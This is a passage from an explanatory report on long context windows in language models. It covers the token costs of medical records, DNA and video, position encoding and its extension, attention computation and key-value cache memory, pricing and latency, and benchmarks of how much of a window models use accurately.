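A patient's record combines codes, measurements, dates and notes. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes converting the coded events in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients, into text. Each event took a median of 7.41 tokens with Mistral's tokeniser. The researchers kept each patient's latest events, up to a limit of 2,048 events and 16,000 tokens. At the median rate, 2,048 events take about 15,200 tokens.

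A million-token window would hold about 135,000 such events. Many patients have longer histories than those in MIMIC-IV, which mostly covers intensive and emergency care. Records in another collection, EHRSHOT, often span decades and contain thousands of events, according to *EHR-RAG* (2026). A history of 10,000 events would take only 74,000 tokens, though long written notes or scans would add to that.

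Many medical models have much smaller windows. One model compared on MIMIC-IV accepts only 496 tokens. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next events in a patient's history. Its original window of 8,192 tokens was too short for much of that history. The developers doubled the window, but a method that had worked on smaller models made this one omit the markers for the end of a hospital visit when the input was long. They changed the method and trained the model on another 435.6 billion tokens, more than it had processed before the extension.

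A longer medical record usually helps a model at first. In *CliCARE* (2025), which tested cancer records at 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens, longer inputs generally gave better results. *Traj-CoA* (2025) used longer patient histories to predict lung cancer, and measured how well a model ranked patients who developed it above those who did not. An ordinary language model improved as the input grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, then became much worse at 64,000. When a chain of agents worked through the record in pieces of 8,000 tokens, the predictions kept improving up to 160,000. The older parts of the records therefore contained useful evidence that the single model could not use.

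Longer records reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) divides records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens into four groups by length and compares the accuracy of answers to questions about them. The accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, fell sharply as the records grew longer, while some others were less affected. The Poro-2 models, which have a limit of 8,192 tokens, did much worse on longer records.

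These tests predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so the exact lengths at which accuracy fell are probably out of date. But for models that accept 100,000 tokens or more, the size of the context window was seldom the main obstacle. Shortening the input can lower cost and improve accuracy. *From Token to Token Pair* (2026) proposes merging pairs of tokens in medical text without losing information. Selecting only the notes related to a question can shorten the input further. In one group of records in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), this reduced the median input from about 19,000 tokens to 5,000.

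### Genomes

DNA is a sequence of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute and its partners, uses one token per base and has a window of a million tokens. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues first trained it on sequences of 8,192 bases and then extended the length in stages, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The longest human chromosome has about 249 million bases, so Evo 2 can take in only 0.4 per cent of it at once.

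Longer tokens fit more DNA into a context window, but not enough to hold the longest chromosome. The Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, uses six-base tokens. In *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*, it covers 10,026 bases with 1,671 tokens. At that rate, the longest chromosome would need 41.5 million tokens. Six-base tokens also make small changes harder to follow, because changing one base replaces the whole token and inserting one shifts the boundaries of every token after it.

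Most models with very long DNA windows replace some or all of their attention with operations that need less computation. A common choice is the long convolution, which combines bases using learned weights that depend on the distance between them. According to *Transformer models in genomics*, HyenaDNA used this approach to reach a million bases, about 500 times as many as the attention-based models of its time.

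*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters and a window of 16 million bases. Its predictions kept improving further into the sequence, which suggests that it used distant DNA. A whole bacterial genome fits in this window, but the longest human chromosome is more than 15 times as long as the window.

Limited computing power can keep inputs well below these lengths. Processing a million bases with the smaller version of Evo 2 took 16 high-end graphics processors in Lee's *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that many research groups can realistically use such models only on short stretches of DNA. Smaller specialised versions may help. Arc Institute's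 *Evo 2* (2026) reports that one group cut the time and memory needed for later analysis 500-fold by training a compact model from Evo 2 to study how DNA folds.

Even when a DNA sequence fits in a model's context, the model may not capture how distant parts of the sequence work together. Brixi and colleagues hid a sequence of 100 bases among a million random ones, and Evo 2 could retrieve it from different positions. Lee set a harder test, based on how human DNA folds into loops and separate neighbourhoods that affect which genes are active. Lee replaced 5,000 bases with random ones at each of 36 neighbourhood boundaries, and did the same at 72 comparison sites away from any boundary. If a model had learned the role of the boundaries, damage there should have lowered the probability it assigned to the sequence more than damage at the comparison sites did. This happened in only 15 of the 36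 regions.

Lee also gave the model one end of a loop and had it write the DNA up to the other end, typically 175,000 bases away. Only five of ten attempts produced a suitable pair of ends. The generated loops had a median strength of 0.054, compared with 0.388 for the real ones, as predicted by a separate DNA-folding program. The model had learned patterns close to each end but could not coordinate the two ends.

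Lee argues that better results will require models that read DNA in both directions and have data on cell types and physical contacts, rather than longer windows. The tests used small samples and left out the larger version of Evo 2, which might do better. The window is clearly too small for whole human chromosomes, but within a million bases the limit is how well the model captures DNA folding.

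### Audio and video

Multimodal models convert sound and images into tokens, as they do text. According to Google's 2025 documentation, Gemini used 32 tokens per second of audio. It sampled video at one frame per second and used 258 tokens per frame at the standard resolution or 66 at a lower one. The table applies these rates to a window of 1,048,576 tokens, the size of Gemini 4 Argon's. Newer models may use different rates.

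| Material | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Longest recording that fits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio | 32 | 115,200 | 9.1 hours |
| Video with sound, lower resolution | 98 | 352,800 | 3.0 hours |
| Video with sound, standard resolution | 290 | 1,044,000 | 1.0 hour |

These lengths leave no room for instructions or an answer. A two-hour film would therefore fit only at the lower resolution, where small print on a sign may be unreadable.

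Most recordings of speech fit in the context window, but a transcript takes roughly a tenth as many tokens as the audio. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. The audio is worth the extra tokens if tone of voice, overlapping speakers or background sounds matter.

With video, the sampling rate can matter more than the window. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, but the model receives only 3,600, or one per second. This is enough to follow a lecture, but a ball can cross a goal line and bounce back between two sampled frames. A larger window would not capture that moment unless the service also sampled more frames. At the standard resolution, sending all 25 frames would take almost 6,500 tokens per second of video, so less than three minutes of footage would fill the window. When the approximate time of a short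 event is known, it is better to submit a clip of a few seconds, sampled densely, than the whole recording.

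## Positions, computation and memory: what sets the limit and its price

The model has to mark each token's position, compare it with earlier tokens and keep the results in memory, whether the token comes from a novel, a heart trace or a video. Any of these tasks can set the context limit, and the computation and memory also determine much of what a long input costs.

### How a model marks positions

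BERT looks up each position in a learned table of 512 positions. Most later models instead calculate positions with a formula called rotary encoding, which has no last position. Their limit depends on the distances between tokens in their training data.

Rotary encoding works inside attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with different learned parameters. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To compare two tokens, the head multiplies the later token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights and uses them to compute a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values.

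Before the model compares a query with a key, rotary encoding divides the numbers in each into pairs. It treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the first Llama models. At position m, pair j turns by m × 10,000^(−2j/d) radians, where d is the head size and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With a head size of 128, the first of the 64 pairs completes a circle about every six tokens, and the last about every 54,000.

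Turning both arrows makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Tokens 100 and 110 differ by the same angles as tokens 1,000 and 1,010. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that the model stores each key after turning it, so it has to turn each key only once.

The formula works at any position, but the model may fail at positions beyond those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama model that Meta had trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was about 7 within the trained length and over 1,000 beyond it, no better than an untrained model's. The model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900.

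The score is a sum of 64 waves, one for each pair, and training keeps that sum reasonable only at the distances in the training texts. Chen and colleagues fitted such sums to random points. The curves stayed between about −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048, but beyond that their values could exceed 8,000. In the failed example, the evidence is 100 tokens away, but the start of the text is almost 3,000 tokens away, and a huge score for one token near the start can take nearly all the weight.

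Position interpolation, the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed, squeezes the longer text into the trained range:

new position = position × old length ÷ new length

Position interpolation extends the limit from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens by dividing every position by 16. Token 32,000 moves to position 2,000, and token 32,001 to position 2,000.0625. The rotary formula can represent this fractional position, which a lookup table could not. The model then needed 1,000 steps of further training. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps on longer texts raised the usable length only from 2,048 to 2,560.

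The table gives the perplexity of the smallest Llama model on a collection of books. Lower is better.

| Version | At 2,048 tokens | At 8,192 | At 32,768 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Further training only, to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.69 | – |
| Interpolation, to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.95 | – |
| Interpolation, to 32,768 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

The interpolated models predicted better as the text grew, so they were using the extra context. They lost a little accuracy on some short texts, probably because neighbouring positions had moved much closer together.

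Later methods change the rotation less crudely. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes LongRoPE, which rescales the pairs by different amounts and reached two million tokens after training on texts of 256,000. Other developers slow the rotation by replacing the 10,000 in the formula with a larger number. Meta chose 500,000 for Llama 3, according to its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). By the formula, the slowest pair then completes a circle in about 2.6 million tokens.

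### What training on long texts adds

Suitable positions prevent a collapse, but a model must also be trained to use distant information. Meta extended Llama 3's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of training text, according to *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek started its V4 models at 4,000 tokens, then moved to 16,000, 64,000 and a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Starting with short sequences saves computation, as it did for BERT. At the full 128,000 tokens, Meta had to split each training sequence for the largest Llama 3 model across 16 groups of processors.

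The training text needs real connections between distant passages. Developers often fill a long sequence with several unrelated documents, and Meta stopped Llama 3 from applying attention across the boundaries between them. This made little difference in ordinary training but was important for very long sequences. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) describes training on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and whole code collections. This improved retrieval from long inputs more than anything else the company tried.

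In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi reported in August 2026 that lengthening the training window helps at first and then hurts. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same 10 billion tokens, taken from books of at least 65,536 tokens each.

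Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens and then fell, while prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. The pattern was the same at all four sizes. The models with longer windows had used more computation, so too little computation cannot explain the decline. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the improvement in prediction and the drop in scores disappeared.

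Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to what the model has to store. If an earlier chapter names a country's capital, the model can copy the name when the capital comes up again, so it has less need to encode the name in its parameters. It then lacks that knowledge when answering a short question with no supporting text.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached. Some models received documents from the right subject and others received irrelevant ones. Training with relevant documents made models more accurate when the test also supplied helpful documents. But they did worse with no documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more often.

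The exact peaks probably don't apply to leading models, which are far larger and trained on much more text. The tests also used short inputs, so they measured the harm from long training windows but not any benefit on long tasks. The effect may still extend beyond tiny models, since Uzunoglu and colleagues note that the long-context versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3, two families of open-weight models, score below the short-context versions on ordinary tests. A maker that extends a model's limit therefore has to check that it still does well on short questions.

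### Why computation grows faster than the input

With full attention, every head in every layer of a model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. For an input of n tokens, each head makes n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Making an input ten times longer therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

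The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the input, because each token passes through the same parameters however long the text is. Attention therefore takes a growing share of the computation as the text gets longer. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads of size 128 (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026). For each token, the model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications with its parameters, and attention adds about 1.3 million for every earlier token (2 × 128 × 64 × 80).

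By this estimate, attention takes as much computation as everything else once a token has about 53,000 tokens before it. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million would increase total computation more than 50-fold. The million-token case is hypothetical, since Llama 3.1's limit is about 128,000 tokens, but it shows why a developer would want to avoid full attention at that length.

### The key-value cache

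Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones. A model can therefore compute each key and value once and store it in the key-value cache, instead of processing the whole text again for every token it writes. The size of the cache is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the model storing both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, eight key-value heads and a head size of 128. If each number takes two bytes, the cache needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 kB. A token of English takes about four bytes as text, so the cache is about 80,000 times as large as the text.

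This memory is expensive because it has to be close to the processor. Meta's training servers had eight processors with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. If a company ran Llama 3.1 70B on such a server, the parameters would take 140 GB at two bytes each and leave at most 500 GB for all users' caches.

| Tokens in each request | Cache per request | Requests that fit at once |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | 190 |
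| 128,000 | 42 GB | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 1 |

A million-token request therefore uses as much memory as 125 requests of 8,000 tokens each. The cache also slows generation, since a model with full attention must read all of it for every new token.

### Making long inputs cheaper

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three ways to shrink the cache: make each entry smaller, store one entry for several tokens, or share entries between layers. The savings multiply, so a model that halves the size of each entry, stores one entry for every four tokens and shares each cache between two layers needs only a sixteenth of the memory.

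Llama 3.1 70B shrinks its key-value cache by sharing keys and values among heads. Each of its 64 heads has its own queries, but each group of eight uses the same keys and values. A million tokens therefore need 328 GB instead of the 2.6 TB that 64 separate sets would take. The heads in a group lose some independence because their different queries are compared with the same keys. DeepSeek's earlier models went further and stored one small compressed entry for all heads.

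A model can also save memory by storing each number in its cache less precisely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about four bits per number instead of 16 for most of its cache, with only a marginal loss of quality. It keeps eight bits for the most recent tokens, where rounding did more harm.

**Sliding windows.** With a sliding window, a layer applies attention only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 128. The cache stops growing once the window is full, and each new token needs the same number of comparisons however long the text is. But the layer has no direct access to older tokens. Information can still move forward by up to 128 tokens per layer, so 43 layers could in theory carry it about 5,500 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier research that found a much shorter reach in practice. A model that relied only on sliding windows could not look up a definition at the start of a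 long contract.

**Compression and sparse attention.** DeepSeek's V4 models combine a sliding window with two kinds of compressed attention, mostly in alternating layers. In one kind, the model stores one entry for every 128 tokens and compares each new token with all of these entries. At a million tokens, that is about 7,800 comparisons.

In the other kind of layer, the model stores one entry for every four tokens, or 250,000 entries at a million tokens. A small component called an indexer gives each entry a rough score. The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, then applies attention only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, about 0.4 per cent of the 250,000. Using only selected entries in this way is called sparse attention. Both kinds of layer also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

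At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent as much computation and 7 per cent as much cache as V3.2. According to the report, the cache is about 2 per cent of the size that an ordinary design with eight key-value heads would need. For V4-Pro's 61 layers, the formula gives about 250 GB for the ordinary design, so the compressed cache is about 5 GB.

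Merging tokens can blur details such as a single digit in an account number. Sparse attention can also miss a relevant passage if the indexer gives it a low score. The V4 models still did better than V3.2 on LongBench v2, a test of long documents, where V3.2 scored 40.2 per cent before its final training, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. DeepSeek had also improved the training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the new attention.

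V4.1-Flash, which followed in September 2026, adds sharing between layers. Some layers reuse both the cache and the selected entries of an earlier layer, while others reuse only the cache and make their own selection. Sharing and the four-bit numbers together reduce the main cache to 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take 0.89 GB, compared with 328 GB in Llama 3.1 70B. Computation per new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

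**Linear and hybrid layers.** A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with every token. Its memory and computation per token stay constant as the text grows, but the summary can't preserve every detail of a growing input. Millidge (2026) concludes in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* that such layers and sliding windows are less expressive than full attention.

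Many makers therefore mix linear-attention layers with other kinds. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, which cuts the number of pairwise comparisons to a quarter. The comparisons still grow with the square of the input's length, so ten times the text needs a hundred times as many. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones.

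In most sparse attention designs, the indexer still has to score every stored entry for every new token, so its work grows with the square of the input length. Each score takes little computation, but at several million tokens there are too many of them. Millidge arranges the keys in a tree of summaries, so the model can start at the top and follow only the promising branches. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) groups similar keys into clusters within larger clusters. At 10 million tokens, this made one attention layer of a Qwen model 72 times as fast as full attention at reading the input and 42 times as fast at writing, with similar accuracy. In either design, if the model wrongly skips a group near the top, it could miss every relevant token in that group.

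### Prices and caching

OpenAI's surcharge on inputs above 272,000 tokens also doubles the price of cached input, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic first varied its prices with length in August 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token window, as Willison noted at the time. It does not do so for its current models.

The two companies' programming agents reflect this difference. Claude Code lets the current models use the full million tokens by default. OpenAI's Codex shortens its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, and senior OpenAI employees have advised against raising that setting.

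Caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text. The service stores the key-value cache for that opening and reuses it, so it processes only what follows. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to process text on Claude Opus 5 and store it for five minutes, but $0.50 per million to reuse it. For an input of 900,000 tokens, the first request costs $5.63 and each reuse costs $0.45.

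Reusing a long input can still be expensive over many requests. Epoch AI calculates that a typical agent's request, with 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, costs about $0.08 with 100,000 cached tokens and $0.48 with 900,000. Ten such requests cost about $0.81 or $4.81. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the price of the cached part would rise 18-fold between the two lengths instead of ninefold, because the longer input passes the threshold above which the price per token doubles.

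The order of the input matters too, because the service can reuse the cache only up to the first difference. An application that puts the current time on the first line cannot reuse the cache for the document below it. Putting the document first, then the time and question, avoids this.

Stored caches also take up disk space. In DeepSeek's V4 models, the uncompressed entries for the sliding windows would take about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek no longer stores those entries. It rebuilds an approximation of them by reprocessing the last 128 tokens of the opening, which made almost no difference to the model's performance.

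### How long the first word takes

Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the entire uncached input. Epoch AI measured this delay on inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned hidden reasoning off and asked each model to reply with only "OK", so almost all the work was processing the input. The delays below come from curves Epoch AI fitted to its measurements.

| Model | Delay at 100,000 tokens | Delay at 850,000 tokens |
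|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 s | 27.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s |

The delays of the GPT models curve upwards, as they would if the models relied heavily on full attention. Sonnet 5's delay grows in a straight line. Opus 5's measurements also fit a straight line, but vary too much to rule out a curve. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic uses much less full attention than OpenAI. The delay also includes network and queueing time, so it is only indirect evidence about designs that neither company has published.

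Within a million tokens, the shape of the curve makes little practical difference. Terra and Sonnet 5 take almost the same time at 850,000 tokens. But Terra is probably faster on the same text, because current Claude models need about 1.6 times as many tokens for English prose. Terra would take about five seconds to process a text of 500,000 GPT tokens. For Sonnet 5, the same text would be 800,000 tokens and take about 11 seconds.

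The delays of the two designs would differ more with much longer windows. If the fitted trends continued to 10 million tokens, Terra would take about 14 minutes to produce its first word and Sonnet 5 a little over two minutes. Epoch AI treats this as an illustration, not a forecast. OpenAI can also change its design. The part of the delay that grows with the square of the input is 59 per cent smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol, though the newer model is slower on short inputs.

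### SubQ Savant

Like DeepSeek's V4 models, Subquadratic's four-million-token SubQ Savant uses sparse attention that selects positions by their content. In Savant, however, the computation needed for the selection also grows only in proportion to the input length. Subquadratic calculates that each attention layer needs 1/575 of the computation of full attention to read four million tokens, and 1/23 to read 128,000.

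Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token with a million tokens of input and 45.00 seconds with four million. The delay grows almost in proportion to the input, since four times the input takes 4.4 times as long. These delays are not unusually short, as Epoch AI's line for Sonnet 5 gives about 13 seconds at a million tokens and would give 52 at four million if Sonnet 5 accepted that much. The two sets of measurements come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

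Savant stands out more for its price. The table compares it with four smaller or mid-range models from the leading companies, using Subquadratic's listed prices and scores. Prices are per million tokens and scores are percentages.

| | Savant | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Gemini Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input price | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.20 |
| Cached input price | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.075 | $0.02 |
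| Output price | $0.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| RULER at 4 million tokens (finding and combining facts) | 92.6 | – | – | – | – |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 68 | – | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Fin-RATE (financial analysis) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | – | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |

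A full input of four million tokens costs $0.40 on Savant, a fifth of what a million tokens cost on Sonnet 5.5. If its text averaged four characters per token, the company with the three-million-character archive would pay about $0.08 per question, compared with $15 on GPT-6 Astra. Astra is much stronger, so the saving is only worthwhile if Savant can answer the company's questions.

The scores suggest that Savant can answer many of the questions. It is slightly ahead of the other four models at reasoning across documents, but clearly behind Sonnet 5.5 in financial analysis and programming. Its RULER result can't be compared directly with theirs, because the other models accept only a million tokens.

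Subquadratic has tested inputs longer than Savant's limit. The company trained an earlier model, SubQ 1.1 Small, mostly on inputs of a million tokens, yet the model still found 98 per cent of hidden facts in needle tests at 12 million. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*, reports that chief executive Alex Whedon chose to start Savant at four million tokens so that customers could get used to very long inputs. According to Whedon, the firms Subquadratic has worked with typically send only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even to models that accept a million. When the company persuaded them to send much more, their existing applications sometimes improved.

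## How much of the window models use accurately

A model may answer badly even when the text fits in its window. Its usable length, which research papers call the effective context length, is the longest input on which it stays above a stated accuracy on a stated task. This length can vary widely between tasks, because finding one sentence in a long text is much easier than counting everything of a certain kind.

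### From one needle to the whole text

The simplest measurement is a needle test. A tester places a known sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this with the sentence in other places and with longer texts. The test mostly measures word matching. If the hidden sentence is "The caretaker keeps a spare key under the blue flowerpot" and the question is where the caretaker keeps a spare key, the question shares most of its words with that sentence and resembles no other sentence in the text. Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, points out that models score almost perfectly on such tests, so people often assume that they handle all long inputs equally well, which the scores don't show.

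*Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by the blogger nrehiew, describes harder versions of the test. NoLiMa hides a fact that shares few words with the question, so the model must make at least one inference. In the flowerpot example, the question might be who could help a locked-out tenant. Fiction.live uses stories, with questions that no single sentence answers.

A test can also require more than one fact. The company with the archive of three million characters might ask for the price in one contract, which is a single needle, or the prices in ten. It might ask who owns the firm that took over its first supplier. This question is a chain, because the model has to find the buyer's name before it can look for the buyer's owner. Or the company might ask how many of its contracts have a penalty for late delivery, which means checking them all.

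Small error rates compound when a model has to follow a chain of steps or count many items. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 77 per cent of five-step chains but only 28 per cent of 25-step chains. If it detects each penalty clause 99 per cent of the time, again with independent errors, it finds all of 100 clauses in only 37 per cent of attempts.

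### From scores to a usable length

Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly at 64,000 tokens, 85 per cent at 128,000 and 65 per cent at 256,000. Drawing straight lines between these results gives a usable length of 192,000 tokens for a tester who requires 75 per cent accuracy and 96,000 for one who requires 90 per cent.

A threshold leaves out what happens beyond it, where accuracy may decline gently or collapse. The area under the accuracy curve, or AUC, covers the whole range:

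AUC = sum of (width of each interval × average of the scores at its two ends) ÷ total width

In the example, this is (64,000 × 90 + 128,000 × 75) ÷ 192,000, or 80. The AUC is an average score that gives long inputs more weight when they are spaced further apart.

### Usable lengths in 2024 and 2025

In *Needle Threading* (2024), Roberts and colleagues measured usable length for a range of tasks. They tested 17 models on lists of random identifiers paired as keys and values. Because the identifiers were random, the models could not guess answers from general knowledge. In the single-needle task, the model received one key and had to return its value. In the chain task, the value of one pair was the key of the next, and the model had to return the last value.

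The lists ranged from about 1,000 to 630,000 tokens, as counted by Llama 3.1's tokeniser. Roberts and colleagues set the threshold at 75 per cent and gave the results in characters because the models' tokenisers split identifiers so differently. The table shows five of the models, with lengths in thousands of characters. In the fourth column's task, the model had to find for itself all ten keys that contained an asterisk.

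| Model | Context limit | One needle | Ten given keys | Ten keys meeting a condition | Five-step chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,472 | 315 | 430 | 220 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,236 | 132 | 294 | 44 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 309 | 169 | 309 | 121 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 214 | 214 | 214 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 214 | 138 | 124 | 60 | 0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2.47 million characters but stayed above the 75 per cent threshold for retrieving one needle only up to 315,000 characters, or 13 per cent of its limit. It did not reach the threshold on five-step chains at any length. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a usable length for such chains, which was a few pages.

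Ten needles look easier than one for some models because the researchers calculated the two figures differently. The one-needle figure is the accuracy at the worst position in the list, while the ten-needle figure is the average accuracy over all the needles.

Most models also followed a chain much better when each link came later in the list than the one before. Roberts and colleagues repeated the test in prose by inserting invented events into Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, and there the models followed almost no chains that ran backward. In lists of identifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 25 short chains at once as well as it followed a few, but following several at once in Gibbon's text was much harder for the models. A score on artificial data can therefore overstate how well a model handles real documents.

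In mid-2025, Epoch AI compared how accurately models use long inputs on two tests, Fiction.live and MRCR. In MRCR, the model has to retrieve one passage from a long conversation that also contains similar ones. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the input length at which the line crossed 80 per cent. It then averaged each model's two lengths.

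| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Length at 80 per cent accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,530 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 130,000 | 9,638 |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

Llama 4 Scout had the longest stated limit of any model, but its usable length was 464 tokens, one of the shortest. A model that scores below 80 per cent on a single page of text has trouble with the questions themselves, so this figure is poor evidence of how length affects Scout. Scout might still find a plain needle in a far longer text.

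Estimates of usable length are also unstable. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same date in their names and were probably almost the same model, yet their estimated usable lengths were about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. When accuracy falls slowly with length, a small difference in scores changes the usable length a lot. If a model loses three percentage points each time the input doubles, scoring five points higher at every length would make its usable length more than three times as long.

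The 877,000-token figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also partly an extrapolation, because the Fiction.live test stopped at 192,000 tokens. Epoch AI used the easiest version of MRCR, which includes one similar passage to confuse the model. With seven such passages, the same model scored above 80 per cent only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

Nevertheless, the best models' usable length by this measure rose more than 250-fold in nine months. Epoch AI estimates the yearly rate at about 3,000-fold, with a confidence interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

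### Eight abilities up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest measurement so far. It tested 26 models on eight abilities with 6,438 questions. For most abilities it used eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million.

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the right one of eight similar passages in a long conversation |
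| Aggregation | Combine facts scattered across the input, for example to compare how often things occur |
| Reasoning | Follow links through a network |
| Question answering | Pick out the passages that answer a question from a large collection |
| Learning from examples | Classify a new item by the labelled examples in the input |
| Code | Answer questions about a software project, or repair it |
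| Memory | Recall details of a long series of conversations |
| General assessment | Answer questions from two existing tests of long documents |

Huang and colleagues calculated an AUC for each of the first seven abilities. The general assessment uses its documents at their original lengths, so its score is the same for every range. They then grouped the abilities into basic operations (the first three in the table), applications (the next four) and the general assessment, and took the harmonic mean of the three group scores. A low score reduces a harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54.

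Each model has one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The table shows ten of the 26 models.

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens | Decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
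| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (with reasoning) | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% |
| GLM-4.7 (without reasoning) | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

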